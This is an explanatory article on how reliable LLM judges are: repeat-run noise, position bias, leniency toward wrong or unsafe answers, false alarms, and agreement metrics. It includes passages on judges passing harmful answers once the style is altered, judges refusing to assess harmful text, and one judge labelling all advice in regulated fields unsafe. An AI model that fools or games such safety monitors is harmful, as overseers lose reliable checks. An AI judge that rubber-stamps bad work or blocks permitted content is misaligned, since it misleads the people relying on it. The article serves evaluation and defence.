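The flip rate also varied widely between questions. The median was only 4 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge had eight questions on which more than 20 percent of its verdicts flipped. The highest rate was 56 percent. A rate above 50 percent is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Verdicts on knowledge and role-play were mostly stable, while those on coding, writing and reasoning varied more. Each subject had only two to four questions, so this pattern is only suggestive.

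Yagubyan then calculated how many repeats a team would need for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 runs.

| Questions | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable ones | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable ones | 15 | more than 50 |

The figure of 11 is high because of the close calls. If every question had the average flip rate, each run would match the majority with a probability of 0.864, and the chance that at least two of three runs match would be

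$$0.864^3 + 3 \times 0.864^2 \times 0.136 \approx 0.95$$

so three repeats would be nearly enough. But on a question where the judge splits 60 to 40, even 11 repeats recover the majority only about 75 percent of the time. A team can save money by running everything three times and spending more only on the items where the runs disagree. When a verdict is still split after 15 runs, "too close to call" is probably a better description than either label.

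Individual scores were noisy too, with a typical deviation of 0.6 points. That gives a single score a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so an 8 and a 9 from single runs are not evidence that one answer is better. Yagubyan attributes 45 percent of the variance in scores to noise. That share would probably be lower in everyday use, because the answers in the study were all good and differed little in quality.

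The study's design limits what it shows. Both judges are small OpenAI models that were more than a year old when the paper appeared in June 2026. Repeating a comparison 11 times recovers the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. And because the order of the answers was random, the flip rate doesn't separate chance from any effect of order. At temperature 0 the flip rate fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, with one question still at 50 percent. Yagubyan suspects that small numerical differences on the provider's servers caused the remaining flips. But if the order was random in those runs too, a judge that always picked whichever answer came first on that question would also have a flip rate of about 50 percent.

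### Do large swings mean an ambiguous rubric?

According to Lagonsin, Google treats large swings between runs as a sign that the scoring rubric is too ambiguous. The unwanted gift example fits this explanation. The shop's rubric requires a next step, and the reply might end with "Let us know if you need anything else." The judge gives a 5 in runs where it counts this as a next step and a 1 or 2 in runs where it doesn't.

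Changing the prompt can affect stability. On ten of the questions, Yagubyan compared two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, though the second also contained step-by-step instructions. The flip rate changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Because of the added instructions, these changes may not be due to wording alone.

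A judge's self-agreement also depends on the criterion. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at the level of chance. When judges rated summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 agreed with themselves well on coherence and consistency, but every judge had low self-agreement on fluency. Fluency may be a vague criterion. Nearly all the summaries may also have been fluent and so received similar scores. Alpha measures a judge's disagreements with itself relative to the overall spread of its scores, so when that spread is narrow, small variations lower alpha sharply.

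Temperature is an equally plausible cause. Sunkavalli's judges scored essays at a temperature of 0.7, and most of the variation between repeats was attributed to sampling, based on a comparison with runs at temperature 0 that used the same rubric. So before rewriting a rubric, a team should rerun the unstable items at temperature 0. If the scores still swing, random sampling wasn't the main cause.

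If the differences between runs disappear at temperature 0, the rubric may still be at fault, because the judge may be choosing the likelier of two readings every time. If the rationales from the original runs differ on what counts as a next step, the rubric needs a definition. If they use the same definition but give different weight to the reply's strengths, the item is probably borderline. The shop can also have two staff members grade the same replies. If they also read the rubric differently, it is ambiguous, but if they agree easily, the problem more likely lies with the judge. Finally, the shop can clarify the rubric and compare fresh runs of the old and new versions.

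Low variance doesn't show that a rubric is clear or that the scores are right. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two runs per essay were enough for a dependable score, but averaging more runs didn't make the scores more accurate.

### The swap test

When a judge compares two answers, the team can show it each pair in both orders, A-B and B-A. A sound judge picks the same answer both times. Suppose the shop has its judge compare the old and new chatbots' replies to 100 customers, once in each order, with no ties allowed.

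| What the judge picks | Pairs | Wins for first place | Wins for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reply in both orders | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Whichever reply is first | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| Whichever reply is second | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 112 | 88 |

The position flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, here 20 out of 100, or 0.20. Position bias is how far the judge favours one place overall. Norman and colleagues define it as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the answer in first place. In the example, the answer in first place wins 112 of 200 comparisons, or 56 percent, so the bias is 0.06.

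A team needs both the position bias and the flip rate because an unstable judge can have no position bias. If the judge had favored the first answer in ten of the 20 unstable pairs and the second answer in the other ten, the position bias would be 0, but the flip rate would still be 0.20. The bias matters most when one system always comes first. If the old chatbot always came first, it would win 16 of the 20 unstable pairs, compared with 4 if it always came second.

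Some swapped verdicts would have changed anyway. As in their padding test, Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share that changes on a plain repeat:

$$E = (1 - RR) - (1 - CR) = CR - RR$$

RR is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the options are swapped, and CR is the share that stay the same after a plain repeat. If 12 percent of verdicts change after a swap and 8 percent change after a repeat, the order of the options accounts for about 4 percentage points.

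### How much order matters now

Position bias used to be severe. Norman and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 with flip rates of 25 to 50 percent across a range of judges. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that eight models from early 2025 still chose "Response B" about 61 percent of the time, a position bias of 0.11. Part of that preference may have been for the label, since neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced it by 4 to 7 percentage points.

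In the 2026 experiment by Norman and colleagues, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The table gives results for seven of the judges that also went through repeated runs. All figures except those in the last column are for MT-Bench.

| Judge | Retest reliability | Position bias | Flip rate | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
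| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |

A judge with low position bias can still be unreliable. MiniMax M2.7 hardly favours either position overall, yet 18 percent of its verdicts change when the answers are reordered. It also has the lowest retest reliability of the seven, so many of those changes may be due to chance. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct but often hard to identify, 13 of the 17 judges in the repeated runs flipped more often than on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often.

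The exact size of the bias is uncertain. In a swap test without ties, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate, but for Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several other judges the two figures are about equal. The figures come from separate sets of runs, and ties may explain the discrepancy. If a tie counts as a comparison that the first answer didn't win, a judge that declares many ties gets a high bias score without favouring either position. The flip rates don't have this problem. They show that order changed nearly a fifth of Qwen's verdicts on MT-Bench and more than a third on JudgeBench.

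The newest evidence is mixed. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers hardly affected their five 2026 judges. But in *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between an original machine-learning study design and a copy with a planted flaw, and many chose correctly in only one order. Claude Opus 4.6, among the least biased judges on MT-Bench, had one of the most visible position effects on this task. The results may differ because spotting a subtle flaw in a research design is much harder than comparing two chatbot replies.

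Even the direction of the bias can vary. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini seemed to prefer the first answer, A, which won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. But the paper also uses A for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the result is hard to interpret. When *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a swap test on summaries, the same model picked whichever answer came second both times in 83 percent of its order-dependent cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 cases and picked whichever came first both times only once. A published figure for a model is therefore a poor substitute for a swap test on the team's own material.

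### Stable but biased

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the highest retest reliability in the Norman study and also the strongest position bias. Both can be true because a retest repeats the same comparison with the answers in the same order. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict in every repeat and have a position flip rate of 100 percent. Both models also ran at temperature 0 with reasoning switched off, which probably raised their retest scores by making verdicts more repeatable, including those that depend on order.

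Lukassen and colleagues found the same combination in typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These models were more consistent than the 2026 LLM judges, but all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Ding (2026) notes more generally in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that a model can give the same answer repeatedly because it favors a certain option position, not because the answer is correct.

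Norman and colleagues therefore recommend at least three runs at temperature 0 together with a swap test. When retest reliability is above 0.95, they advise checking that position bias is below 0.10 before calling a judge reliable. That limit is lenient, because a bias of 0.10 means one position wins 60 percent of comparisons and the other 40. A team that runs its judge at a higher temperature should also repeat the test at that setting.

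### Running both orders

The usual remedy, set out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to ask the judge in both orders, accept the verdict if it stays the same and record a tie if it changes. In the shop's example, that leaves 80 decisions and 20 ties, and neither chatbot benefits from its position. Asking twice also doubles the number of calls and the cost.

Recording a tie when the two orders give different verdicts can also discard a correct one. In *Tampered ML*, when a model chose the original design in only one order, a separate LLM judge checked the reason it gave for that choice. The more capable models had identified the planted flaw in more than 86 percent of these cases. When a correct answer exists, it makes more sense to send the disagreement to a person, with both rationales.

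Random order needs fewer calls, only one per pair. It is often good enough for ranking two chatbots over thousands of messages, because each gets the favoured position about equally often. But position bias can still make the better chatbot's lead look smaller than it is, and random order can't correct individual verdicts.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options may not fix the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge that order shouldn't influence it, but in Padolsey's tests, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points with one style of label. The instruction had different effects with other labels.

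Another approach is to predict which verdicts will flip when the options are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a pair in one order. For all four judges in the study, these classifiers predicted flips better than a baseline that didn't use the activations. A team could then run the second order only when a flip is likely. It would need access to the model's internals, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

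### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Teams don't have to write all these tests themselves. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free, open-source tool for testing judges, which the research organisation RAND released in February 2026. A team supplies graded examples and its judge's model, prompt and rubric. The tool uses a language model to alter the answers, and a person can accept, edit or reject each altered version. The tool then runs the judge on the altered answers and reports how often the verdicts are correct.

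Some alterations, such as paraphrasing an answer, changing its length, or adding blank lines and spaces, should leave the verdict unchanged. Others make the answer clearly break the rubric, so the verdict should change. For AI agents, the harness can edit individual steps in the record of a task. Its stability test sends exact duplicates, much like the multi-pass check.

Dev and colleagues tested the harness on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. In the stability test, the average score was 83 percent on FORTRESS and 68 percent on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks with mostly yes-or-no verdicts. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, it was 37.5 percent. The finer scale probably explains much of the drop. But the score is the share of verdicts that match the expected grade, so a judge that gave each essay the same wrong grade on every run would also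 score low.

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. On the essays, however, the three layout tests averaged 35, 40 and 52.5 percent, about the same as the 37.5 percent for exact duplicates in the stability test, so the layout changes may have caused little of the disruption. Most tests used only about ten items, and a single essay could move a judge's score by 10 points.

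For a PASS or FAIL judge like the shop's, the harness covers repetition and several kinds of rewording. It scores answers one at a time, and the tests Dev and colleagues describe don't include swapping the order of two answers. A team with a pairwise judge has to add that test, using a short script or Padolsey's open-source suite, which measures position bias under different labels and instructions.

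## Wrong and unsafe answers that judges pass

A judge can return the same verdict in every run, with the answers in either order, and still approve a wrong answer. Google warns that judges may miss faulty or unsafe outputs at a high rate, though Lagonsin gives no figure. A single figure wouldn't be enough, because a judge that rarely passes bad answers may often reject good ones, or the reverse.

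### Two rates instead of one

Suppose the shop's staff have labelled 1,000 chatbot replies, 920 of them acceptable and 80 unacceptable. The judge then marks the same replies.

| Staff label | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (920) | 900 | 20 |
| Unacceptable (80) | 60 | 20 |

The true positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes, here 900 of 920, or 98 percent. The true negative rate is the share of unacceptable replies that it rejects, here 20 of 80, or 25 percent. A judge with a high true positive rate and a low true negative rate is lenient. Safety researchers often use "positive" for harmful content, which swaps the two rates.

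This judge agrees with the staff on 920 of the 1,000 replies, but a program that passed every reply without reading it would do equally well. Google warns that when most of a test set is valid, a lenient judge looks accurate even though it misses the errors. A chance-corrected statistic such as Cohen's kappa would expose the problem, but the two rates also show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict.

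### Feedback on 366 student programs

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a National University of Singapore study of 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students wrote for 69 assignments. Six language models corrected the programs and commented on particular lines to help the students. Human experts labelled every comment as valid or invalid. Of the 5,973 comments, 453 (7.6 percent) were invalid. Four in five of these gave wrong advice, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

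Fourteen models then judged the comments. Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version, the test results and the comments. It first had to find the program's mistakes, then write a short analysis of each comment before labelling it, so it had room to reason.

Most of the judges passed more than 96 percent of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5 percent of the invalid comments, the highest share of any judge, but passed only 83.8 percent of the valid ones, the lowest share. At those rates it would agree with the experts on about 81.5 percent of the comments, while a program that passed every comment would agree on 92.4 percent. A team that chose its judge by overall agreement would therefore reject Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it caught the most invalid comments.

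The judges also tended to miss the same comments. More than a quarter of the invalid ones got past all 14 judges, while all 14 caught only 2 percent. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the research group's own summary for general readers, compares this to rubber-stamping. The comparison is fair for the passes, because a PASS from a judge with a true positive rate of 96 percent and a true negative rate of 25 percent raises the chance that a comment is valid only from 92.4 to 94 percent. A rejection is more informative, because about a third of the rejected comments would be invalid, compared with one in 13 overall.

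### Voting and regression

Jain and colleagues wanted to help developers decide whether to switch to a new model, so they tested how well judges could estimate what share of a model's comments were valid. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the experts' figure.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
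| Majority vote, after repairing unusable verdicts | 4.8 |
| Rejection if 4 of 14 judges object, after repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression with five labelled sets | 1.2 |

The worst single judge was too strict. It estimated that 75.2 percent of one model's comments were valid, while the experts' figure was 92.8 percent. The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7 percent of the verdicts were missing or in the wrong format. A comment needed eight passes out of 14, so every missing verdict counted against it.

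The rule with four objections, which the researchers call a minority veto, offsets leniency by letting a few strict judges reject a comment. The repairs barely affect it, since a missing verdict is not an objection. But its true negative rate is only 30.9 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for the majority vote. The estimate is accurate mainly because the errors nearly cancel. Among 1,000 comments, the veto would wrongly reject about 42 valid ones and wrongly pass about 52 invalid ones. The researchers also needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best threshold.

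The regression estimates each judge's leniency and corrects for it. The expected share of comments from model *i* that judge *j* passes is

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = g_i\,v_j^{+} + (1-g_i)(1-v_j^{-})$$

where *g* is the share of the model's comments that are valid, *v*⁺ is the judge's true positive rate and *v*⁻ is its true negative rate. The first term covers valid comments that the judge passes, and the second covers invalid comments that it also passes. For example, if 90 percent of a model's comments are valid and the judge's rates are 97 and 25 percent, the judge passes 87.3 percent of all comments correctly and 7.5 percent wrongly. It therefore reports that 94.8 percent are valid.

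With 14 judges and 14 models, there are 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknown values. The pass rates alone can't determine the unknown values, because a high pass rate may mean a good model or a lenient judge. Without human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. The researchers therefore penalized estimates that differed from the values known from the experts' labels, and they weighted the true negative rate ten times as heavily as the true positive rate. With one labelled set, the regression matched the best voting rule, and with five, its error fell to 1.2 points.

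The 1.2 figure is the average error over six tests, in each of which the researchers calibrated on five of the six labelled sets and predicted the result for the remaining model. The 2.8 for the veto is the largest of six errors, so the comparison favours the regression. The six models were also so alike that ignoring the judges and guessing that each model would match the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The method assumes that a judge's two rates stay the same from one model to the next, which may fail if better models make subtler mistakes. It also corrects only the overall share of wrong comments, so the developer doesn't learn which comments are wrong.

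### Why judges lean towards approval

Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness bias. One likely reason for it is that rejecting an answer takes more work than passing it. To reject a comment on a program, the judge has to work out what the code does and find the error in the comment. If it finds no error, it passes the comment. This would explain why every judge passed so many invalid comments.

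Omissions are probably even harder to notice, because there is no wrong sentence to find. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reviews a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on answers about topics such as visas and credit scores. The judge was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. It overlooked missing warnings even though the prompt included a question about them.

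The prompt may contribute too. In the Singapore study, the researchers told the judges that the comments came from a teaching assistant, which might make a model more inclined to defer, though they didn't test other wordings. Long lists of rules also make judges more lenient. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues compared verdicts on one rule at a time with verdicts on a whole set of rules. Their example is an answer that calls melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that the answer broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the answer against OpenAI's full published rules for its models, which include the same rule. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules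 in every model they tested, and the verdict on the full set was almost always the more lenient one. Asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training of the judge did.

The 25 percent figure comes from one difficult task and from models released by mid-2025, and Jain and colleagues leave open how far it applies elsewhere. Russell reports much higher rates at MagicSchool, where the team tested synthetic failures that it had made deliberately obvious. Depending on the type of failure, a single run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught between 73 percent (for mathematical errors) and 100 percent, with a median of 100 percent. A judge's true negative rate therefore depends heavily on how visible the errors are. The kettle reply falls somewhere in between, because a judge can find its error only by comparing the reply with the policy.

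### Harmful answers

A lenient safety judge passes harmful answers as safe. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the answers in a test set, and the share of harmful answers that judges passed rose by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that judges respond to surface features that usually accompany safe answers.

The 2026 evidence suggests that only some judges now have this weakness. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested eight judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, and changes in style barely affected most of them. However, one older model reversed about a fifth of its correct "unsafe" verdicts when the style changed, compared with 0.5 percent when it judged the unchanged reply again.

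Safety judges can also be too strict. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process audio, compares its judge's verdicts on 500 answers with labels from people who hadn't seen those verdicts. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 harmful answers but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. With safe answers counted as positives, that gives a true negative rate of 98 percent and a true positive rate of 86 percent. In all 43 cases, the model had refused the request and then added something harmless on the same topic, such as advice on prevention, so the judge seems to have reacted to the topic.

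*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found mostly false alarms. It compared several older safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found their accuracy close to chance on the unusual outputs that security tests produce. The sample contains only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, and people considered 78 percent of them harmless. The sample therefore tests for false alarms well, but it can't show how many harmful answers judges miss in general.

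The wording of the judge's prompt can change the results as much as the choice of judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and used each to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the prompt. For GPT-4.1, the share varied by only 2.1 points. Even prompts that differed in phrasing but not in structure or the role they gave the judge produced gaps of up to 20 points.

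Most of that movement came from requests involving copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the total. The rate varied by 39.6 points on those requests, compared with 4.3 on chemical and biological requests, 3.5 on cybercrime and zero on harassment. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text counts as harmful is debatable, so it makes sense that small changes in wording alter the verdict. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt was right or how many harmful responses any of them missed.

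Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar divide between obvious and debatable harm. Six judges rated the safety of answers to requests about violence, crime and self-harm, and to requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance. For English answers, Krippendorff's alpha across the judges was 0.60 for the overt harms and -0.04 for the regulated fields, which is no better than chance. The judges still gave the same label 74 percent of the time in the regulated fields, because most of them called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of those answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Without human labels, either side could be right. Because the judges don't share a default, the team has to decide first whether to allow such advice and put the decision in the rubric.

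### A more favourable study

Biskupski and Kleber were much more positive in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (March 2026). They tested 37 general-purpose models with five types of prompt on 534 items and concluded that LLM judges are a viable alternative to human reviewers for basic quality and security checks. Six of their eight datasets contain undesired content, such as harmful or illegal advice, personal information and phishing messages. The other two cover whether an answer is true and whether two statements mean the same thing.

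The best judge, GPT-4o with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, reached an F₁ score of 0.96. This score combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right, with recall, the share of undesired outputs that it flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here "positive" means undesired content, so recall corresponds to the Singapore study's true negative rate. A judge that caught only 25 percent of bad outputs could have an F1 score of at most 0.40, even if every output it flagged were bad. Performance therefore differed greatly between the two studies, and the choice of models is unlikely to be the reason, because both used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges.

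The tasks differ much more. Recognising a phishing message or instructions for a crime takes no calculation, and the judges received a reference answer for the questions about truth. To find a wrong comment on a student's program, a judge has to work out what the program does. The labels also differ, because a single person labelled all of Biskupski and Kleber's items. They balanced their datasets so that about half the items were bad. The score of 0.96 came from the best of many combinations of model and prompt. Biskupski and Kleber had dropped the weaker models and prompts after a first round on part of the same data, so the remaining scores are probably slightly higher than they would be on new items.

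They also found that models trained specifically to detect harmful content did worse on average than a small general model, Qwen2.5 7B, when they had to apply custom criteria. One of them, Granite 3 Guardian, did better than Qwen in four of the six categories it was built for, though. Asking a judge to review its own first verdict made almost every combination worse. Self-critique worked better for Yin and colleagues, whose judges hadn't explained their first verdict.

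Some judges returned no verdict. Llama 3.3 sometimes refused to assess harmful text, and content filters blocked so many inputs that Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude three OpenAI models. If a team's software treats a missing verdict as a PASS, it will let through some of the answers the judge is meant to catch.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a judge as good as the best one in that study can be nearly useless for finding rare failures. The table shows the results of checking 100,000 answers if the judge passes 96 percent of good answers and rejects 96 percent of bad ones.

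| Share of bad answers | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,000 | 2,000 | 96% |
| 10% | 9,600 | 3,600 | 73% |
| 1% | 960 | 3,960 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 96 | 3,996 | 2% |

The judge has the same error rates in every row. In the last row it still catches 96 of the 100 bad answers, but it also flags 4 percent of the 99,900 good ones, or about 4,000. When only 0.1 percent of answers are bad, the judge would have to pass 99.9 percent of good answers for half its flags to be right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes the general point that the meaning of a verdict depends on the share of bad answers in the data, even when the judge's error rates stay fixed. A team that tests its judge on a balanced set and then uses it on live traffic moves from the top of this table towards the bottom, where a larger share of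 the flags is wrong.

### MagicSchool's false alarms

This happened to MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Its 21 evaluators flag suspected failures, without blocking replies, so that analysts can investigate and improve the products. Over six months, the evaluators reported about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks, and a second LLM judge did not confirm 94 percent of those failures. One day, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent. Staff had to investigate to learn that the products were fine and the vendor had upgraded the judge model.

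The team ran all 21 evaluators on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The evaluators raised 4,002 flags, and only 24, or 0.6 percent, were correct. Much of this is because real failures were rare, as fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 52,000 verdicts should have been a failure. But two evaluators produced about 60 percent of the flags. One checked for shallow answers and flagged 55 percent of all cases, and the other checked for typical signs of AI writing and flagged 44 percent. Both qualities are matters of degree, so a judge that checks for them will find them almost anywhere.

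Russell describes three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** For most evaluators, the same judge now checks a case three to five times, and the case counts as a failure only if every run fails it. The software stops at the first pass, so most cases need only one call. Cases with split verdicts go on a separate list with lower priority.
- **A judge model for each evaluator.** The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for most checks of mathematics and structure.
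- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the whole response. Others no longer let a single item on a checklist trigger a failure. The rubric for flattery, for example, used to fail any response with three phrases of strong praise close together, even if it also corrected the student's work.

After the changes, the evaluators raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 (49 percent) were right. To check that the evaluators hadn't simply become lenient, the team tested them on the 570 obvious failures mentioned above, 12 to 79 per evaluator. They caught all 570, including some that eight evaluators had missed before.

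The improvement is large but may be overstated. The team tuned its settings on the same 2,482 cases, so results on new cases could be worse. The auditors checked the 88 later flags by hand but used fixed rules for some of the 4,002 earlier ones, and those rules may have missed a few correct flags. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags concerned responses that were cut off or malformed, so the 49 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a flag for bias or student safety is right.

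The perfect score on obvious failures doesn't extend to borderline ones either. If a judge fails a bad answer in 80 percent of runs and the runs are independent, all five runs will fail it only about a third of the time. MagicSchool accepts this because its evaluators add to a list for analysts, and separate safeguards operate while students use the products. Russell considers the rule unsuitable for front-line moderation, where a missed failure reaches the user. The online shop could use it to compile a weekly list of chatbot errors worth fixing. If the judge decides whether the kettle reply goes out, a fail in one run should be enough to hold the reply until a member of staff has read it.

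## Measuring agreement with human reviewers

The second part of Google's audit compares a judge's verdicts with those of expert human reviewers. Google recommends chance-corrected metrics because the plain percentage of agreement can hide a judge's leniency when most test answers are valid. Lagonsin doesn't name a specific metric, but Cohen's kappa is the most common.

Suppose the shop's staff label 1,000 chatbot replies, 900 as good and 100 as bad. The judge passes 96 percent of the good replies and rejects 25 percent of the bad ones, about the same rates as a typical judge in the Singapore study of student programs.

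| Staff label | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Bad | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the staff on 864 + 25 = 889 replies, or 88.9 percent. A program that passed every reply would agree with them on 90 percent.

### Cohen's kappa

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

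The observed agreement is *p*ₒ. The expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often the raters would agree if each gave out the same number of passes and rejections as before, but at random. In the example, the staff pass 90 percent of the replies and the judge passes 93.9 percent. By chance, both would pass 0.9 × 0.939 = 84.5 percent of the replies and both would reject 0.1 × 0.061 = 0.6 percent, so *p*ₑ is 0.851 and

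$$\kappa = \frac{0.889 - 0.851}{1 - 0.851} \approx 0.25$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The program that passes everything has a kappa of 0 because its observed and expected agreement are both 90 percent. Google's warning is therefore sound, and kappa reveals the problem. The usual labels for kappa values are less helpful. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a guide for practitioners, classifies 0.25 as "fair" agreement, which is generous for a judge that passes three-quarters of the bad replies.

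Kappa also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. A strict judge that passed only 67 percent of the good replies and rejected 90 percent of the bad ones would have a kappa of 0.25 too. It would pass 10 bad replies instead of 75 but reject 297 good ones instead of 36.

### When bad answers are rare

A judge's kappa can change even when its error rates don't. The table shows how a better judge scores on three mixes of good and bad replies. This judge passes 96 percent of good replies and rejects 90 percent of bad ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two rates.

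| Share of bad replies | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.0% | 0.86 | 93% | 96% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 0.77 | 93% | 71% |
| 1% | 95.9% | 0.30 | 93% | 19% |

Kappa falls from 0.86 to 0.30 even though the judge is equally good at recognising each kind of reply. A team therefore can't compare a kappa from a balanced test set with one from live traffic, or set a single minimum kappa for all its judges.

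Still, the fall isn't just a statistical quirk. It reflects the growing share of wrong rejections, which balanced accuracy doesn't show.

### Alternatives to kappa

The simplest alternative is to report the true positive and true negative rates separately, as Jain and colleagues did in the Singapore study. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators* makes a similar case for judges that give a yes-or-no verdict. It argues that correlation metrics, among which it counts kappa, are hard to translate into performance in production, such as the share of bad responses a judge will catch.

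Two rates don't always settle which of two judges is better, since each judge may lead on one of them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for combining them. Most of these researchers work at Meta, and their concern is choosing a judge to compare how often different models misbehave. They start from Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

$$J = TPR + TNR - 1$$

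TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. When two models are compared, J determines how much of a real difference shows up in the judge's verdicts. If one chatbot's share of good replies is 5 points higher than another's, the gap measured by the lenient judge in the example, with a J of 0.21, is only about 1 point.

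In one case from Collot and colleagues, two judges look for violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A finds 76 percent of the violations and clears 85 percent of the other responses. Judge B finds 57 percent and clears 92 percent. B is more accurate overall, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49. The paper doesn't calculate kappa for this case, but its counts give 0.38 for A and 0.42 for B, so B would also rank higher on kappa despite missing more violations.

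They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2 percent of cases, compared with 67.5 percent for plain accuracy. This supports balanced accuracy less than it appears to, because the simulation gave each judge the same error rates on every model, and under that assumption J largely determines how well a judge ranks models. Balanced accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally serious, but a shop that wants to stop bad refund advice may care much more about one of them.

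Krippendorff's alpha is closely related to kappa, but it also works with more than two raters and with scores on a scale. Like kappa, it changes with the share of bad answers. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting either kappa or alpha as the main figure. Collot and colleagues object to both because they measure consistency between raters, while a team choosing a judge wants to know how often the judge is right.

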